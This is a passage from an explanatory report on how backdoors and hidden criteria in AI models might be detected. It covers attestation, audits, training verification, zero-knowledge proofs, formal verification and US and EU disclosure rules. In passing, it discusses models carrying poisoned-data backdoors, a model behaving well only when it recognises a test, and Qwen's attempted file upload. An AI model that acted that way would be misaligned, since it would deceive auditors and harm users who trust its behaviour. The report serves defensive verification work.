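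A similar system would have made the first Grok incident harder to hide. If xAI had included the prompt in the measurements and users' apps had refused any version missing from a public log, whoever changed the prompt at 3:15 a.m. would have had to log the new version or cut users off. But attestation does not show whether instructions are good or bad. An attested engine control unit in a Volkswagen would have correctly reported that it was running the genuine firmware, which contained the defeat device.

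PCC also makes it harder to single out one user and route their requests to a compromised server. An outside company's relay hides the device's internet address, and the equipment that distributes requests is not given the sender's identity. The model still has to process the text of the request, however, so a trigger in that text would reach it.

### Audits inside attested hardware

Attestation can also link an audit to the model that users later receive. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed a procedure for a developer who won't show the weights and an auditor who won't show the test questions:

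1. Both send their files, encrypted, to an isolated part of a computer that neither can look into.
2. That computer runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
3. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When a user later sends a request, similar hardware checks that it has loaded the audited model, then signs a statement linking the reply to that model and its score.

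The developer can't train the model on the questions, because they stay secret, and can't quietly substitute another model after the audit.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without isolation and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Isolation made processing about 2.2 times as expensive, and not using a graphics processor made it about 22 times as expensive. They expect that using graphics processors with similar protections could reduce the overhead to about five times.

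The prototype had too little memory for the full model, so it used a compressed copy with four bits per weight. The copy answered 51.4% of one benchmark's questions correctly, while the full-precision model scored 58.9% in a somewhat different set-up. The procedure lets a developer audit the compressed copy and deploy the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. But that statement does not show that the two behave alike, and a fault could exist in only one of them.

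Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which result to believe, but a flaw in any one of these systems could expose the model's weights and the audit questions. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the hardware will sign an accurate record of that good behaviour, but the record won't show how the model behaves outside tests.

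### Checking a training transcript

Neither a commitment nor an attestation shows where a model came from. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed an early method for checking this. The developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training, which contains the data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Repeating the whole training run would be too expensive, so the verifier uses cheaper checks:

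- **Memorisation.** Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well. The verifier subtracts the model's error on the passage from its average error on text it has not seen. Suppose that the average is 3.20 and that the error on the passage falls from 3.20 to 3.05 between two checkpoints. The difference rises from 0 to 0.15, which suggests that the model trained on the passage in that period.
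- **Distance.** An unusually large change in the weights between two checkpoints suggests undisclosed training.
- **Retraining.** The verifier repeats a suspicious segment and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint, allowing for small differences between computers.

Choi and colleagues tested these checks on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They also tested the memorisation effect on public models with up to a billion parameters. If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the new checks require about 1.3% as much computation as the training, not counting any retraining. The checks detected made-up checkpoints and transcripts that joined two separate runs.

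Undisclosed additions are harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of passages they don't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights changed more than usual, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy. But a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. They say the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, which may need only a few examples.

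The method also requires the developer to settle the training data before training starts, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. That kind of training may have taught Qwen to upload files. The verifier has to see the data and weights, which developers usually want to keep secret.

### How public randomness closes one gap

Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. As the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues showed, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in numbers that merely look random. Choi and colleagues limit this freedom by deriving all the random numbers from one seed:

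seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, and r is a 32-bit number the developer chooses. Changing even one letter of the data produces an entirely different order and different starting weights, so the developer can't tailor the data to a known order.

The developer can still try about 4.3 billion values of r. Suppose one in a million sets of starting weights has a useful flaw that the developer can recognise before training. The developer would need about a million attempts on average to find one, much like a designer searching for a weak elliptic curve.

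Public randomness would prevent this search, as it would for curves. The developer first publishes commitments to the data and code, then takes r from a lottery draw named in advance. With one attempt instead of 4.3 billion, the developer has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the flaw. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses a public source of randomness to set the order of the training data.

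The commitments also need to go on a public list, so that the developer can't abandon an unlucky run and start again unnoticed, and the verifier needs to know that training began from the prescribed weights. For the cosine model that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, someone who has the weights can check this by regenerating the random numbers, because training never changes those numbers. In most networks, training overwrites the starting weights, so the verifier also needs a proof of training.

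### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data or weights. The developer writes each step as equations between whole numbers, then proves that the secret numbers satisfy every equation and match the published commitments.

Rounding is a simple example. To show that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues require a number r for which

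2a + c = 2cb + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c

Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, which rounds to 3. The left side is 39 and 2cb is 30, so r is 9, which is allowed. If a dishonest developer claimed the answer was 4, then 2cb would be 40 and r would have to be −1, which is not allowed, so the developer could not produce a valid proof.

Training involves an enormous number of such operations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, calls training substantially harder to prove than a model's individual answers.

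*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the one before.

Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first systems to prove the training of a deep network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, so a thousand steps would take about ten days. That classifier was the largest model in the paper's comparison whose training any system had proved.

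In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The order matters because a developer who saw the text first could train a model to do well on it. The proof does not show how the model was trained, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training".

| Work | What it certifies | Model | Reported cost |
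|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one image | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | Up to 328 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | One evaluation on 512 tokens | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | One evaluation on 512 tokens | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |
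| Schnabl and colleagues | A test result, by attestation | Language model, 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |

The times in the third and fourth rows are sums of separately measured operations on artificial data, not timings of a complete proof. They also exclude the commitment to the weights, which is needed only once and took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

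These figures also suggest that a proof of a language model's training is still far off. For a model with 125 million parameters, Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 15.7 seconds for 512 tokens. The GPT-2 training run described above used 8.8 billion tokens, about 17 million times as many. At the same rate, one graphics processor would need about eight and a half years to prove the predictions alone, and a proof of training would also have to cover every adjustment to the weights.

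*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters, even for individual answers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends these proofs for occasional audits in which people don't want to trust any hardware, and attestation when they are willing to trust it.

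### Questions about a committed model

Once a developer has committed to the data and weights, outsiders can ask questions about them. In ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, an outsider supplies a function, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that they computed it on the committed data and weights.

One of their examples concerns a service that recommends films. A user suspects that it is secretly pushing a film down the rankings, and wants to know where the model really places it. The developer compares the film with a random sample of others. To estimate its position to within a margin ε with 90% confidence, the sample needs

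n = ln(20) / (2ε²)

films. For a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 600 films, and the audit cost $0.42. For a margin of 1 point, it is 14,979 films, and the cost was $10.59. Checking whether any of 1,020 training images resembled a copyright holder's picture cost $108. An audit that required training the recommendation model twice, to see how a change would affect it, cost $8,456. The training costs are estimates based on the measured cost of proving individual steps.

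The outsider has to state the question precisely. For the copyright audit, someone must decide how similar two images have to be to count as a match. If the limit is too strict, a cropped copy may go undetected. Suppose a tax authority wants to rule out the secret list of favoured taxpayers that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagined. It could ask whether the model's decision ever changes when only the name on a return changes. If the list used tax numbers instead of names, the developer could truthfully prove that it doesn't. No function tests for every hidden rule the authority has not thought of.

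Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also warn that their system does not protect against poisoned data. If someone adds 50 fraudulent loan applications marked "approved" to the training set, the developer can commit to the whole set, train on it as promised and produce a valid proof, even though the model has learned from the fraudulent examples. An auditor could detect them with a suitable question, but would have to know what to look for.

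### Formal verification

Formal verification gives the strongest assurance about a program's behaviour. Engineers write a mathematical specification, then prove that the program follows it for every possible input, including those that testers would not think to try, such as a secret trigger.

In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked it. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on one type of processor, which removed the need to trust the compiler on that processor.

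The result depends on the specification. Consider two requirements for a login program:

- If the password is correct, the program grants access.
- The program grants access if, and only if, the password is correct.

A program with a secret master password satisfies the first requirement, because it still admits everyone with a correct password. It violates the second, so an attempt to prove the second would fail and expose the backdoor. The two requirements differ by only a few words, and a reader told only that the program is "formally verified" can't tell which one the engineers proved.

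A specification can also contain the backdoor itself. A program proven to implement NIST's 2006 description of Dual EC perfectly would use the standard's constants P and Q, and anyone who knew the secret relation between them could predict its output. To rule this out, the specification would have to require that the output be unpredictable even to someone who had chosen the constants. Dual EC does not meet that requirement, so no proof could show that it does.

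In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified narrow properties of small neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, in an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. One property concerned how the system rates the option of giving no warning when another aircraft is far away and much slower. Engineers could state this property precisely because the inputs were a few quantities such as distance and speed.

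Some requirements for a language model are just as precise, such as never producing a particular string. But nobody has a mathematical definition of an honest answer or a fair summary, and the number of possible inputs is far larger. A developer could prove that a model never outputs a certain password and still not know whether it favours one country's interests when it discusses policy.

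## How documentation, audits, reverse engineering and cryptographic methods compare

None of the methods in the earlier sections can show whether a system hides anything at all, which is what users most want to know. Each answers a narrower question and depends on someone's honesty or competence.

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs | Whom one must trust | What a clean result shows | What it cannot show |
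|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | How does the developer describe the system? | The published text | The developer | Readers found no false statement | Anything the developer left out |
| Black-box testing | How does the system behave on these inputs? | The ability to run it or send it requests | The testers | Failures are rare in the conditions tested | Behaviour behind a trigger nobody tried |
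| Audit | Is there anything suspicious in the source code, training data or records? | Whatever the developer hands over | The auditors, and the developer to hand over everything | Competent people found nothing in what they received | Missing material, and flaws that look like accidents |
| Reverse engineering | What does the finished product do? | A copy of the program, table or weights | The analysts, unless others repeat the work | The analysts found no mechanism of the kind they sought | Intent, and backdoors that no efficient test can detect |
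| Reproducible build | Did this program come from this source code? | Source code, build tools and the binary | The rebuilders and their compiler | The program matches the source | Whether the source is harmless |
| Commitment with attestation | Is this the system that auditors examined? | A published hash and a signed statement | The makers of the hardware | The same system is running | Whether that system behaves well |
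| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Did the model come from the committed data and procedure? | The proof, but not the data or weights | The cryptographic assumptions | The developer followed the stated procedure | Whether the data contained poisoned examples |
| Formal verification | Does the program meet this specification on every input? | The program and the specification | The authors of the specification | The program meets it, even on inputs nobody tried | Anything the specification omits |

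The methods are stronger in combination. For an ordinary program, reviewers can read the source code, independent people can rebuild the program from it, and attestation can show that a server is running the result. The reviewers may still have missed something, or the compiler or the hardware may be corrupt. For a large language model, reviewers can't read weights the way they read code, and proofs of training, which would take the place of rebuilding, are still far from practical for models of that size.

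Outsiders can often test or reverse engineer a product without the developer's permission if they can get hold of it. Audits, attestation and proofs of training need the developer's cooperation, which a dishonest developer can refuse, so they mainly help honest developers show that they are honest. A refusal is weak evidence either way, because honest developers also have trade secrets to protect.

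### How the documents fell short

The times in this table run from different starting points, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Shortcoming | Case | What exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld reasons | DES | Outsiders rediscovered the secret technique, and a designer then published the criteria | 17 years from adoption |
| Withheld reasons | Simon and Speck | Delegates' votes pushed the NSA into publishing a rationale, which left many questions open | 4 years from publication of the ciphers |
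| Unexplained constants | Dual EC | Analysis of the published equations | 14 months from the standard to the public talk |
| Unexplained constants | Juniper's replaced constant | Juniper's own announcement, then reverse engineering | About 3½ years |
| False account | Streebog and Kuznyechik | Reverse engineering of the S-box | 7 years from the first standard to the simplest structure |
| Misleading purpose | Volkswagen's "acoustic condition" | Road tests, then an admission | About 8 years from the first known test curves |
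| Source that did not match the program | XZ Utils | A slow login, then inspection of the release archive | 34 days |
| Source that reviewers could not match to the program | Huawei | Audit | More than 6 years from the opening of the centre |
| Disclosure that few noticed | Certicom's patent application on Dual EC | Cryptographers eventually read it | More than 7 years from publication |
| Disclosure absent from the launch post | Claude Fable 5 | Critics read the system card | Hours |

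Publishing more material did not reliably lead to faster discovery. The DES tables and the Streebog S-box were public from the start, but outsiders still needed years to understand them. The XZ Utils backdoor and the altered Grok prompt were found quickly because they disrupted ordinary use, whereas the replaced constant in Juniper's equipment had no visible effect and lasted for years. The table includes only solved cases, so its times probably understate how long hidden criteria and backdoors last.

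Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions and Qwen's attempted upload belong to none of these groups, because nobody has shown that xAI or Alibaba knew about the behaviour and left it out of their documents. The documents may have been as complete as the developers could make them. If so, a rule that punishes concealment would not have helped, but more testing before release might have.

### What documentation does well

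Specific claims are easier to refute than vague ones. The Russian designers wrote that they had enforced no secret structure on their S-box, so Perrin could calculate how unlikely the table would be if that were true. His discovery would not have contradicted them if they had written only that the table was secure. Volkswagen's statement that its cars posed no unreasonable risk to public health, "to the best of" its belief, was much harder to disprove.

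Documents also help auditors decide where to look. Readers could use Coppersmith's list to learn which properties of the DES tables to check, and Contag and colleagues used Bosch's function sheets to work out what to search for in the firmware. A document that claims to be complete is especially useful because finding a single unlisted item proves it false. US regulators required carmakers to list every auxiliary emission control device, so Volkswagen's omission counted against it whatever its engineers had called the device.

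False documents can also make their authors liable. Prosecutors can seldom punish a company for giving a vague impression, but they can compare a signed application with the firmware. Finally, a candid developer can disclose a criterion that tests would probably miss, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's hidden limit.

### US rules on "unbiased AI principles"

The US government has made vendors' documents its main evidence about one kind of hidden criterion. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them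 or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

That exception makes the second principle largely a rule about disclosure. A vendor that instructs its model to favour one party's view of taxation could plausibly comply by showing users the instruction, but would break the rule by hiding it. The order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

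The director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. They must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

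The system prompt is instead on a second, optional list of items an agency can request, along with the methods and results of bias tests, the kinds of output that filters block, any training done outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. A reseller may also have to disclose filters or prompts it added to someone else's model. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible.

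Each agency judges whether the documents are sufficient, and the memo provides for no independent audit. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. The memo exempts national security systems and models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence. It lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

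Compliance would show that a vendor had made certain statements and that an agency had accepted them, but it would reveal little about undisclosed criteria. One suggested test uses pairs of prompts, such as the same question about a politician from each party. It would detect unequal treatment only on the subjects tested. The neutrality principle covers only intentional partisan or ideological judgments, so a behaviour that a model learned by accident would not breach it. Neither would a backdoor that sends out data or a rule that favours the vendor's own products.

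The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many federal contracts, has since written its own clause, effective from 19 October 2026. The clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond accurately and objectively. On request, they must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to the principles, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

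The clause relies less on the vendor's own claims than the memo does. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. This would cover a change like the altered Grok prompt if the contractor knew about it.

GSA also distinguishes fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public, from open-weight models. Main contractors must pass the clause's requirements on foreign control down to suppliers of open-weight models, but not to suppliers of fully open ones. This distinction fits the evidence from Qwen, whose published weights gave users no warning of the attempted upload.

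The original principles remain in force elsewhere. On 20 October, the Pentagon issued contract templates for applying the executive order and the budget office's memo, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, which relied on a DefenseScoop report.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of developers, because it applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market and not just to government suppliers. Article 53 requires four documents:

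| Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results | The AI Office of the European Commission and national authorities, on request |
| A description of what the model can and cannot do | Companies that build it into their own products |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | The Act does not require publication |
| A summary of the content used for training | The public |

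In the technical documentation, developers must explain the reasons for their key design choices and the assumptions behind them, and state what they designed the model to optimise for. They must also describe where the training data came from and how they selected it. Models under a free and open-source licence do not need the first two documents if their weights and architecture are public, unless the Act classifies the models as posing a systemic risk.

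If a developer's documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and may request access to source code. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" when the office asks for it. Volkswagen's list of devices was accurate but partial, so a list like it would count as "incomplete".

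*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties possible a year later. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice or show that they comply in another way. When Wan and colleagues wrote, seven of the companies they studied had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had signed part of it, and Alibaba and Meta had signed none of it.

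Full compliance would give the AI Office a much better account of a model than the public gets, but it would not rule out a backdoor. The public summary describes the main sources of data, and a backdoor may need only a few examples. If 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each taught a hidden behaviour to a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, they would make up one ten-millionth of the data, and an honest summary of the main sources would not include them. The rationale has a similar limit, since developers can explain only what they meant to do. If Qwen accidentally learned to upload files, no statement of its design goals would have included that.

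### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers publish. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses the size of its training data. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the 13 companies averaged 41. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

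The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The 30% fall after 2024 is not a measure of how much more secretive companies became, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made many of the others stricter, and assessed a different set of companies. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14, and the researchers had to search for public information about the other six. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

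For the three developers whose models the report examined earlier, the scores in the most relevant categories were:

| Category | Anthropic | Alibaba | xAI | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25% | 17% | 0% | 31% |
| Properties of the data | 0% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Risks | 60% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Policy on how the model should behave | 100% | 50% | 75% | 67% |

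These scores are for Claude 4, Qwen 3 and Grok 3, all older than the models in those cases, but the pattern is still informative. Companies disclose most about how a model ought to behave and least about its training data. Access to training data was probably the auditors' biggest advantage in the blind audit of a model with a planted objective. Test results are also hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. If a model has already seen the questions, its score is weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

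A high score on the index does not mean a model is safe, because the index records only whether a company disclosed something, and Wan and colleagues could not inspect the systems to check whether the disclosures were true. For several indicators, a company has to disclose only the five largest sources of a kind of data, which would leave out a small set of poisoned documents. A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it, which is honest and useful, but the information is still missing.

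### Whether more documents would help

Companies disclose more when asked. In 2024, when the index first invited them to submit reports, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But participation halved the next year, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to increase transparency on many of the most opaque subjects. Developers can choose to be open, as IBM did, but little compels them to. This, along with the liability that comes with a signed statement, is the best argument for legal requirements.

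Liability deters a dishonest developer more when the chance of getting caught is higher. Volkswagen's criminal fine of $2.8 billion comes to about $4,700 for each of the 590,000 cars it sold in the United States. If the company had put the chance of discovery at 10%, the expected fine would have been about $470 a car, and cheating would have been profitable if it saved more than that. At 50%, the expected fine would have been about $2,400. Volkswagen also faced other costs, so the real deterrent was larger. Requiring documentation allows a developer to be penalized for false statements, but road tests, audits or reverse engineering are needed to raise the chance of discovery.

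Critics of heavier requirements worry about false assurance. An official who has received every document on a list may feel that they have checked the model, when they have only confirmed that the documents were submitted. US regulators certified Volkswagen's cars for years based on its applications and laboratory results. The risk seems greatest where the buyer cannot test the product, which is a reason to prefer GSA's clause to the budget office's memo on this point.

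Confidentiality is a harder objection, because some secrets protect users. Withholding the DES criteria protected them, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding Fable 5's limit. Companies also have commercial secrets, and copyright lawsuits give them a reason to say little about training data. GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

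However, developers may sometimes overstate the conflict between security and disclosure. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about how they protect their weights to earn the point for it, yet cited security as a reason for withholding other information. A developer can also show sensitive material to a regulator in confidence, as under the EU Act. The public then has to trust the regulator, much as readers of the Senate committee's summary on DES had to trust the committee.

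Documentation requirements are harder for some developers to meet than for others. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to reduce the compliance burden of its June draft. It said the obligations that contractors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the draft, partly because it might have excluded open-source AI. These companies have an interest in lighter rules, but the difficulty is real, because someone who publishes a model for free may have no contract with the firm that sells it to the government and no reason to fill in that firm's forms.

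Stricter rules could also make developers less candid. After critics attacked its hidden limit, Anthropic removed some of the details from the system card. A competitor with a similar limit might decide it is safer to say nothing. Punishing omissions as well as false statements, as the EU does for answers to the AI Office, reduces this temptation. But the office can fine a developer for an omission only if a tester, an employee or a rival discovers it.
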